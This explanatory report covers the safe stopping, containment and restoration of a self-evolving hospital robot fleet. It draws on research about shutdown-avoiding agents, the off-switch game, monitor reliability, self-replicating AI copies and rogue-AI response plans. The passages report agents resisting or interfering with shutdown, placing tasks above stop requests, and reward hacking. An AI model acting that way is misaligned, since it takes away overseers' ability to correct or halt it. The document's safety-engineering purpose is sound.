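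Even then, the standard will not cover a humanoid that works on a hospital ward. It applies to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots elsewhere. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. More broadly, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. A hospital that buys a humanoid before 2028 will have to agree with the maker on the robot's safe state and test it.

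### Two demonstrations in China

Two public demonstrations in 2026 suggest how an ordinary stop can fail, though the cause of each is unconfirmed. Neither robot is known to have been self-evolving.

In an incident that went viral, a humanoid robot kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hands in Shaoxing on 7 September. He had started the robot's program a few seconds earlier, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. But Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reports that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause.

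The engineer regained control after he picked up the remote, so for a few seconds he had no way to operate the robot. A loss-of-signal stop might not have helped, because a remote can keep transmitting while it lies on the floor. Factories deal with this by giving operators a switch they must keep holding, so the machine stops if they drop it. A second person with a separate stop, standing out of the robot's reach, would add further protection.

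The other robot was on show at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that its remote connection apparently failed and that it then fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Staff struggled to turn it off, and a column in Mint says they had to pin it down first. If the connection did fail, losing the signal should have put the robot into a safe state, but evidently didn't.

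The columnist, Mala Bhargava, argues that a robot in the home should have a hardware switch that cuts the power to its movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's compliance. The case of the Beijing robot suggests that people must also be able to use the switch without coming within reach of moving limbs. The hospital could fit buttons on both sides of each robot, so that staff can reach one if it falls over, and give them a handheld stop that works from a few metres away.

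### When a robot learns from its stops

Stopping a learning robot, unlike stopping an escalator, may change how it behaves later, because the robot can learn from each stop which actions earn reward. Perez points out that an AI system can also model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that a robot can learn to avoid interruptions without any wish to survive. They studied reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside. Carrying boxes then earns only 0.5 per attempt on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner would prefer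 that it carry boxes.

#### Why Q-learning differs from Sarsa

Whether a robot picks up this habit depends partly on how it calculates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods. Both keep an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and after every step they move that estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the best next action
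- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the next action the robot actually takes

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When staff stop the robot, the forced stop becomes its next action. Sarsa includes that stop in its estimate, while Q-learning still uses the best action the robot could have taken.

A second example from Orseau and Armstrong, adapted here to the hospital, shows the effect. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 for each delivery through a quiet corridor and 1 for each delivery through a busy one, and that γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, always using the busy corridor is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, and always using the quiet one is worth 1.8. If staff stop the robot at least half the time once it is in the busy corridor, and it earns nothing when they do, the busy corridor is worth less than 1.75.

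A robot using Sarsa would learn to take the quiet corridor, where nobody stops it. A robot using Q-learning would keep its original estimates, 2 and 1.8, and return to the busy corridor as soon as staff let it. Orseau and Armstrong also give a version of Sarsa that avoids the problem. After an interruption, this version calculates the target using an action the robot would normally have chosen, instead of the stop.

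#### What the proof requires

The mathematical guarantee assumes that pressing the button stops the robot only some of the time at first, with the probability rising towards 100% as the robot learns. This condition is there because a robot that staff always stop in the same situation may never explore enough to learn the best behaviour. A hospital needs a button that works every time, so it should accept that its robots may deliver less efficiently in places where staff often stop them.

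Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They mention policy search, a method often used to teach robots to walk, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. Scheduled interruptions may also need a different solution. If the fleet stops at 2 a.m. every night for its update, the robots should finish urgent deliveries beforehand, so they need to plan for the stop without trying to prevent it.

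A fleet that stores lessons as text could develop the same habit without using either method. It might record that the corridor beside the children's ward "causes delays" when robots are late there because nurses press the stop button. Its records should therefore label these events as staff interruptions, not failed deliveries. Deleting the interrupted trips would not be enough, because this can introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If staff mostly stop robots in crowded corridors, the remaining records would make crowded corridors look easier than they are.

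### The off-switch game

A robot that can plan ahead may have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody has ever used it. For example, a delivery robot can't complete a delivery once it is turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly how much an action is worth to her. Whether the robot lets her switch it off depends on this uncertainty. It can act at once without asking her, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

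Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If e is the rate at which she makes the wrong decision, the options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Waiting for a human who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Waiting for a human who errs at rate e: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

A perfect human blocks the action only when it would do harm, so her veto saves the robot from the loss of 20. If she makes mistakes, she sometimes blocks a good action or allows a bad one. With an error rate of e, waiting for her is worth 8 − 12e, while acting without her is worth 4, so waiting is better only if e is below one third. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2 and the robot does better by bypassing her.

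Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that when the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. They also accept that a robot shouldn't defer to everyone, and write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

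#### Objections

As a robot learns, it also becomes more certain, which weakens its reason to wait. The table shows the same calculation for robots that are more confident the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
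| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

An experienced robot would therefore have reason to bypass a nurse who is wrong in more than about one in 50 decisions. Researchers call a general version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can about what people want, their corrections no longer give it useful information.

The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that its initial beliefs match the true odds, but a robot in a misevolved fleet could be 99% sure that a harmful action is right, and so have little reason to wait when people most need it to.

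A veto might also carry little information when the person giving it hasn't made a mistake but lacks relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases in which the players don't see the whole situation. For example, a nurse may stop a robot without knowing that it is carrying urgent blood. The robot, which does know this, could calculate that it should ignore her. The hospital would still want it to stop, because she may have seen something that its sensors missed.

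#### Later work on robots that accept shutdown

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The original model used specific bell-shaped and exponential formulas, which the later paper describes as unrealistic. The more general model makes the robot's choice easier to predict, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to defer when those statistics favour acting.

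Other work suggests that choosing better goals will not easily solve the problem. Perez cites three theorems showing that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. Some will instead try to get the button pressed. For example, a delivery robot might block a corridor to get itself switched off, leaving its deliveries undone.

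Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores a scheme in which a powerful system shuts itself down. Perez objects that the scheme works only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which no engineer can guarantee.

The hospital should test its stops on groups of robots as well as on single ones, because robots may respond differently when they are together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each accept human intervention on their own can resist it as a group when each takes the others' behaviour into account. In tests of 17 AI models that Financial Express reported in September 2026, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

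### Keeping the stop path outside the robot's control

The safest response to these results is to build a stop that works whether or not the robot has a reason to accept it. The whole stop path must lie outside what the system can change. For the delivery fleet, that path includes:

- the buttons, their wiring and the part that cuts motor power
- the transmitter for the loss-of-signal stop, and the timeout
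- the maximum speed and the braking settings
- the keys that authorise a fleet command or a new software version
- the switch that freezes updates, and the stored baseline

The speed limit belongs on the list because a faster robot travels farther after a stop command. If an update raised the maximum from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, the stopping distance would grow from 1.1 to about 1.7 metres, even with the same brakes. A separate controller with fixed software should enforce the limit, whatever speed the learned policy outputs.

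A simple controller that is completely separate from the learned software can't distinguish a person from a curtain, so it will stop the robot for both. Nvidia offers a more sophisticated safety system that interprets sensor data and lets a humanoid keep working when conditions are safe. Amit Goel, a senior director at the company, told Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. This communication could prevent many needless stops, but it also gives a faulty update more ways to affect the safety system. A reasonable compromise is to let the safety system read data from the learned software, but not let the learned software change anything in the safety system. The button and the timer that cuts motor power should work without either of them.

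A fixed stop path doesn't prevent the robots from learning to avoid the people who use it. Staff can test for this by stopping a random 1% of trips, or about 60 a day, for one minute each. The fleet would lose little more than one delivery a day. Staff should make these stops in some corridors but not in similar ones, then compare how often the fleet uses each group over the following weeks. If the fleet starts to avoid the corridors with stops, it is probably learning from them. The timing should be random because if staff stop robots only when a corridor is crowded, the robots may be avoiding the crowds rather than the stops.

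### Test schedule and pass criteria

The hospital should test every layer often enough to find a fault before it needs that layer in an emergency. US standards for industrial mobile robots already treat a fleet as a system. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that a part published in 2026 sets out the user's responsibilities. The intervals below are illustrative, and the maker's instructions may require more frequent checks.

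| When | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Press the button on each robot while it moves | It stops and stays stopped until a person resets it |
| After every update | Stop the eight trial robots at full speed, by button and by loss of signal | No robot travels more than 1.2 metres |
| Every week | Cut the signal to loaded robots on ramps and near lifts and fire doors | Each reaches the safe state written for that place |
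| Every month | Send the fleet command to one ward without warning | Every robot there stops within five seconds, and forged commands have no effect |
| Every three months | Freeze updates, revoke all logins and restore the baseline on several robots | No new version appears the next morning, all logins fail within a minute, and the restored files match the baseline |
| Every year | Stop all 200 robots and switch off their servers for an hour | Nothing restarts, and porters complete the urgent deliveries |

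Staff should measure the results with a tape measure, a camera and the hospital's own network records. The robots' logs can support these measurements but shouldn't replace them, because a robot with an inaccurate model of its own body could log the wrong stopping distance. Someone who doesn't depend on the fleet's success should observe at least the yearly test. California's governor similarly called for ongoing outside verification that shutdown mechanisms for AI models work, in an executive order in September.

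The tests should also interrupt robots in the middle of real tasks, when stopping would most disrupt their work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) does this for software agents by taking records of their work and inserting a shutdown request partway through. A digital signature lets the agent check that the request comes from an authorised person. The researchers tested seven AI models, mostly on programming work. One reason agents gave for not complying was that their task took priority. A hospital could use the same method to screen the fleet's planning software before installing a new version. This screening wouldn't replace tests of the buttons, which must work even if the software doesn't comply.

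One successful test may be weak evidence if results vary from run to run. Anthropic gave its monitoring system ten chances to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. Scribner reports that the system never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in some trials but not others, so a single trial could have suggested either that the monitor worked or that it didn't. The hospital should repeat each test at least ten times if it relies on monitoring software to trigger a stop.

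The daily button tests provide much stronger evidence because there are so many. With 200 robots, staff would complete 30,000 tests in 150 days. If none failed, they could say with 95% confidence that the button fails no more than about once in 10,000 presses. But they can combine tests from different days only if the stop path has stayed the same. If the nightly updates could alter it, staff would have to restart the count every morning and would never get beyond 200 tests.

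A robot that fails any stop test should leave service the same day. If a second robot fails the same way, or if the records show that software blocked a stop, the hospital should stop the whole fleet under the thresholds it has already set. The yearly test should also check whether anything is still using the fleet's logins or sending it commands after the servers have lost power. If so, part of the system is running on a computer that the hospital didn't know about.

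## Containing a system that has spread beyond its operator

If a program keeps sending commands to the robots after the hospital has switched off its own servers, it may be running on somebody else's computer. The hospital can't unplug that computer, so it has to find the owner and persuade them to stop the program. In the meantime, the program may copy itself to machines owned by other organisations, and each of them would then have to stop its own copy.

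Suppose the fleet's planning software has copied itself to a rented cloud server and to computers at two other hospitals.

| What has to stop | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own robots | The manager on duty |
| Robots of the same model elsewhere | The other hospitals, or the maker |
| The rented server | The cloud provider |
| The computers at the other hospitals | Their IT staff, who may not know about the copies |
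| Traffic between the copies | Network operators |
| Logins and payments | Whoever issued the logins, and the bank |

These organisations have to coordinate, because one organisation's stop can fail if the others act too late. If the cloud provider deletes its copy on Monday and the other hospitals delete theirs on Thursday, a surviving copy has three days to set up a replacement. Robots that staff restart too early may also receive commands from a copy nobody has found.

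### How close current systems are

To keep running outside its operator's control, a system would have to get onto other computers, obtain enough computing power there and replace its copies as fast as people delete them. The public evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that any system can do all of this. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

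Few test results have been published. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves, but it did not disclose the results. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework from May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University considers it feasible for the next generation of systems to operate outside human control. He infers this from experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, but these abilities differ from the ability to survive on other people's computers. It remains uncertain how far current systems are from being able to survive that way.

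### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they couldn't regain it at all. The first kind calls for a response plan. No response would work in the second kind, so people have to change machines and institutions beforehand to make the same event very costly, rather than impossible, to reverse. He calls this work resilience.

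A response has two stages. Containment stops the system from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, which can include data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the system. If responders reconnect the networks before they finish removing it, dormant copies could restart and responders would have to contain the system again. The surest protection is to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected permanently, though Gruetzemacher doubts that many people would accept this.

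How to contain a system depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, several systems might react to each other too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for this, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like the halts in share trading during a crash. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials should then authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

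| Class of response | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, isolation, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
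| 2: shuts down infrastructure widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

As a rule of thumb, a response is justified only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would do. A Class 2 response could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent and permanent loss of human power. A problem with the hospital's fleet would almost always belong in Class 0.

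The framework is hard to apply in the first hours, when responders may not know whether they face an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher does not cover detection and acknowledges that this is a serious gap. The hospital could reduce the problem by cutting connections automatically but requiring a person to restore them, since an automatic reset could help a system that was working against the hospital.

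Circuit breakers also don't suit every accidental case. Gruetzemacher counts among these cases societies that have depended on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to do without it. If a hospital had replaced its porters with robots, disconnecting the robots would leave it short of porters.

#### Preparing machines and services

One of Gruetzemacher's examples of resilience would suit a robot fleet well. Each robot would need a new cryptographic permit at regular intervals from equipment that people control, and its hardware would not run without one. A copy of the planning software on a foreign server could still send commands, but the robots would stop running once their permits expired.

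Suppose permits last 24 hours and the 200 robots renew them at evenly spread times. If the hospital stops issuing permits, the fleet will make about 3,000 more deliveries before the last robot stops a day later. With six-hour permits, it would make about 750. But a fault in the permit equipment would also stop the whole fleet within six hours, so the hospital would need backup equipment.

Another kind of resilience makes containment less harmful. Gruetzemacher suggests securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that officials are less afraid to order a shutdown. The hospital's reserve porters serve the same purpose on a small scale. Gruetzemacher adds that credible preparations could deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances much as a cautious government would.

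### The order of work

Gruetzemacher bases his stages on the guidance for computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, which moves from detection through containment and removal to recovery. For the hospital's escaped planning software, the work could go as follows:

1. **Identify the affected systems.** Staff look for computers that use the fleet's logins or send commands to its robots, and the maker checks its other customers. Comparing hashes isn't enough, because copies of self-evolving software may have changed since they separated.
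2. **Isolate them.** Each owner disconnects the affected computers but preserves their memory and records for investigators. The owners should agree on a time and act together.
3. **Revoke credentials and payments.** The hospital cancels every login the software could have reached, not just those it is known to have used. The bank blocks the accounts that pay for rented servers.
4. **Protect essential services.** Porters take over the 1,800 urgent deliveries, and IT staff move bed booking to a clean backup. They should prepare this before anyone disconnects a shared server.
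5. **Remove the copies.** Owners rebuild the affected computers from clean backups, since deleting the files they recognise might leave others behind.
6. **Confirm the removal.** Staff reconnect one system at a time with restricted access, and watch for old logins or new commands.

Removal is difficult to confirm because nobody can count copies they haven't found. Two teams that search independently can estimate the total number of copies the way the hospital estimates unreported near misses. If one team finds 60 copies, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The teams have found 80 different copies, so about 20 remain to be found. The true number may be higher, because a well-hidden copy is likely to escape both teams.

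Staff also have to decide how long to watch for surviving copies. If a copy had a 10% chance of revealing itself each day, staff would have a 95% chance of noticing it within 29 days. This calculation doesn't apply to a copy that stays dormant until staff stop watching, which is a reason to rebuild computers even when they appear clean.

#### Removing copies faster than they spread

Suppose the number of copies grows by 20% a day before responders remove any. If N is today's number, g the daily growth rate and r the share that responders remove after each day's growth, tomorrow's number is

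N × (1 + g) × (1 − r)

If the number of copies grows by a fraction g each day and responders then remove a fraction r of them, the number falls only if (1 + g)(1 − r) is less than 1, so r must exceed g / (1 + g). At 20% growth, that is 0.2 / 1.2, or one sixth. For example, 1,000 copies become 1,200, and responders must remove more than 200 to end the day with fewer than 1,000.

| Share removed each day | Change per day | Result, starting from 1,000 copies |
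|---|---|---|
| 10% | +8% | The number doubles in 9 days |
| One sixth | None | The number stays at 1,000 |
| 25% | −10% | Fewer than one copy is left after 66 days |
| 50% | −40% | Fewer than one copy is left after 14 days |

Isolation helps by slowing the system's growth. If it cuts the growth rate from 20% to 10% a day, responders who remove 25% a day need 36 days instead of 66.

Responders may be able to remove only a fixed number of copies each day, so a short delay can decide whether they succeed. If the copies grow by 20% a day, a team that can remove 300 a day will make progress only if it starts with fewer than 1,500, because above that number more than 300 are added daily. After two days, the original 1,000 copies will have become 1,440, which the team can still handle. After three days there will be 1,728, and the number will keep rising despite the team's work. OpenAI took nine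 days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and in that time 1,000 copies would become about 5,200.

This growth rate is invented, and real growth would slow as vulnerable computers ran out. The calculation still shows why organisations should exchange emergency contacts before an incident.

### Global measures of last resort

If responders couldn't remove copies quickly enough, a government might consider acting against computers everywhere at once. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might do this alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI that had spread worldwide, or was about to, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

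| Option | Main obstacle | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Uncertain effect on computers inside buildings | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Shutdown of the global internet | Too many operators and alternative routes | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and military operations |
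| Specialised AI that competes with the rogue AI or removes it | Doesn't exist yet, and may not work | Unintended harm, or a second loss of control |

Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal siding and no windows could reduce the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, so the attack might destroy the power grid but spare the data centres. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. People would also lose the computers and communications they needed to fight what remained of the AI.

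The internet can't be shut down from a single point. The easiest approach may be to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting all the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but wouldn't halt it. None of these measures would remove the AI from the computers it had already reached.

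Vermeer considers defensive AI relatively promising, though highly speculative. One version would use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete its copies. The defensive AI could use whole data centres, whereas a rogue AI would have to steal computing power. However, the defensive AI might need as much freedom as the rogue AI to succeed, and people could then lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly for neutralisation, after containment has stopped the spread, because they don't immediately cut off what a rogue AI depends on.

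Vermeer concludes that these options are unlikely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his conclusion doesn't mean that containment in general would fail. He expects coordinated local and national responses to work better than one global act if governments plan them in advance.

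### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

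In the first part, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

Participants' choices in the first part depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could ruin the response.

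They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of important infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second part, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how, and proposals ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. In two runs, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would also destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

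Smith and colleagues identify three missing capabilities that participants considered priorities:

- **Rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks**, to establish who or what is responsible. Much of the expertise is in private companies, so the government might need agreements with them.
- **More resilient infrastructure**, including backup systems and communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise.
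- **A detailed response plan**, including a way to find compromised machines, robots among them, and shut them down selectively.

The third would be difficult even with a plan. Participants thought the US government had little ability to shut down particular robots across the country, because it would need help from the companies that make and run them, and some of those companies are abroad. Some participants suggested physical switches, because an attacker might control a software switch.

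An exercise like this can show what information people ask for, which choices conflict and which plans they lack. It can't show whether a proposed measure would work. Nor can it show how likely the scenario is, because the designers decided that the AI would escape. RAND largely chose people with an interest in AI policy, who may have been readier to accept the premise. Its analysts also decided afterwards which parts of the discussion mattered most. RAND plans further runs in which participants might have some of the missing capabilities, which would give better evidence of how useful those capabilities are.

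The works by Gruetzemacher, Vermeer, and Smith and colleagues support each other less than they seem to, because they come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, and Gruetzemacher's framework builds on that paper.

### AI emergencies in China's emergency system

China already has a general emergency system that could cover AI. Its February 2025 national plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that require monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

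Zhang and colleagues, who first posted their proposal in November 2025, want to add protection against catastrophic risks. They would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds, as OpenAI and Google do in their frameworks. The table shows how their suggestions fit the system's four phases.

| Phase | Measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds, planned safeguards, direct contact between developers and authorities |
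| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests, checks for suspicious use, monitoring of data centres for signs of rogue copies |
| Response and rescue | Restricting access to the model, cutting off its computing power, reporting the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and regular exercises |

Zhang and colleagues focus on preventing emergencies, an approach they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposal offers little for containing a system that has already spread. Gruetzemacher's framework concentrates on that problem but leaves out detection. China has an advantage because the institutions and laws for the four phases already exist, so officials wouldn't have to invent a chain of command during a crisis.

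The proposal comes from researchers, not the Chinese government, and existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Voluntary promises have also had limited effect. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. Regulators did act quickly in a smaller case, restricting the use of OpenClaw, a software agent, in state-owned enterprises and government agencies after it spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026.

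### Cooperation across borders

A national plan reaches only the computers and companies within that country's power. If copies of the hospital's software were running in two countries and only one country acted, new copies could spread from the other. Participants in every run of the RAND exercise therefore wanted a back channel to China set up before a crisis.

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create something similar. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American text describes a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Both governments also promised another round of talks on risks and benefits, expected "by November 2026" according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese text.

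Progress since then is hard to judge. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. His wording suggests that the channel wasn't yet ready. On 19 November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. By late November there was no public sign that the channel was in use.

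Other disputes could get in the way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, where they could settle the details.

The governments need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, how soon a warning must follow and what evidence should accompany it. These details matter more than the announcement. A warning with no more detail than "an AI agent is attacking hospitals" wouldn't help the other side find the copies, but one detailed enough to help might reveal secrets about a company's model or a country's networks. Even a good warning doesn't oblige the receiving country to shut anything down.

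### Are such preparations worthwhile?

Sceptics can reasonably call the worst scenarios remote. The AI in Vermeer's paper would have to reach both computers and physical machines, keep running without human maintenance, and pursue goals that threatened people on a large scale. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that artificial general intelligence, the technology behind their exercises, is still hypothetical. Sceptics could also argue that attention to rogue AI distracts from everyday dependence on machines, much as the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argues about kill switches.

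The best argument for preparing is that many of the same measures also help against ordinary cyberattacks, so they are useful however likely an escape is. The RAND participants recognised this when they looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible. The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* extends the argument to people who misuse AI, arguing that defences able to stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also stop one obeying a criminal or a hostile state.

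This reply justifies only some of the measures. A hospital would need clean backups, lists of logins, isolated networks and emergency contacts if criminals encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. Building AI that hunts other AI and planning nuclear explosions in space have to be justified by the extreme scenario alone. A hospital with a limited budget could first buy whatever would help against both ransomware and the extreme scenario. Robot permits would also qualify, since an intruder who had taken over a delivery robot couldn't keep it running for long without them.

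## Deciding whether the robots may return, and under what supervision

Once the robots have stopped and nobody is finding more copies of their software, managers will want them back. With 60 porters, the hospital falls 3,600 deliveries further behind each day, and the pressure to restart grows with the backlog. That is a bad time to decide the rules for their return, so the hospital should write them before it has to stop the fleet.

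### Rollback, repair or retirement

Once staff have saved the evidence and recreated the incident on the test track, they choose a remedy according to what they have found.

| Remedy | When it fits | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the baseline | The baseline passes the test that the changed version fails | Make sure the fleet doesn't learn the fault again |
| Repair | The baseline has the same flaw, or the update procedure produced it | Test the repaired version as if it were new |
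| Retirement | Nobody can find the cause, or the fault comes back after a repair | Find other ways to do the work |

After a rollback or a repair, staff test the fleet again and let it return a few robots at a time.

### How a fault survives a rollback

Rollback is usually the quickest remedy, but reinstalling the approved baseline replaces only the files that belong to it. It doesn't remove the notes, skills, logins and records that a self-evolving fleet leaves behind, and any of these can bring the fault back. The experiments on this problem used software agents.

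An agent's notes can preserve a wrong explanation of a failure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that could return its surroundings to an earlier state while keeping its notes on what had gone wrong. In one household task, it failed to clean a hand towel in a sink and concluded that the sink couldn't clean things. Its first three rollbacks didn't go back far enough to undo the step that had caused the failure. The fourth did, but the agent immediately repeated that step because its notes still contained the wrong explanation. The researchers chose this single case to analyse, so it doesn't show how often notes mislead an agent.

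A fault in one skill can spread to others, because agents build new skills from old ones. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) found that removing a faulty skill and every skill derived from it worked better than removing the faulty skill alone. The fleet's update log should therefore record which older skills each new one came from. Some skills are harmless alone but give conflicting advice when an agent uses them together, so there is no single faulty skill to remove.

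Other effects lie outside the agent. *EvoUndo* (2026) examined 197 cases in which agents had changed their own tools or supporting software in ways they could not safely undo. Conventional repair methods fixed none of them, partly because the agents had too few undo operations to choose from. Even the best choice among these would have fixed only 48 cases, while a larger set could fix 191. All 197 cases were already failures, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary rollback fails.

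The fleet may also relearn the fault from the same experience. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this risk in February, after one of its models began earning rewards in training without doing the tasks properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not pick up the same habits again.

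| What can carry the fault back | What hospital staff should do |
|---|---|
| Notes in memory | Restore the notes saved with the baseline, or check each newer one |
| Skills built on a faulty skill | Remove all of them, using the update log |
| Logins, and settings in lifts or doors | Cancel or reset them in those systems |
| Records that the nightly update learns from | Exclude the ones that taught the fault |
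| Body model | Measure the robot again |

The body model needs new measurements because the baseline describes the robot as it was on the day of approval, before any later wear.

### Five conditions for a return

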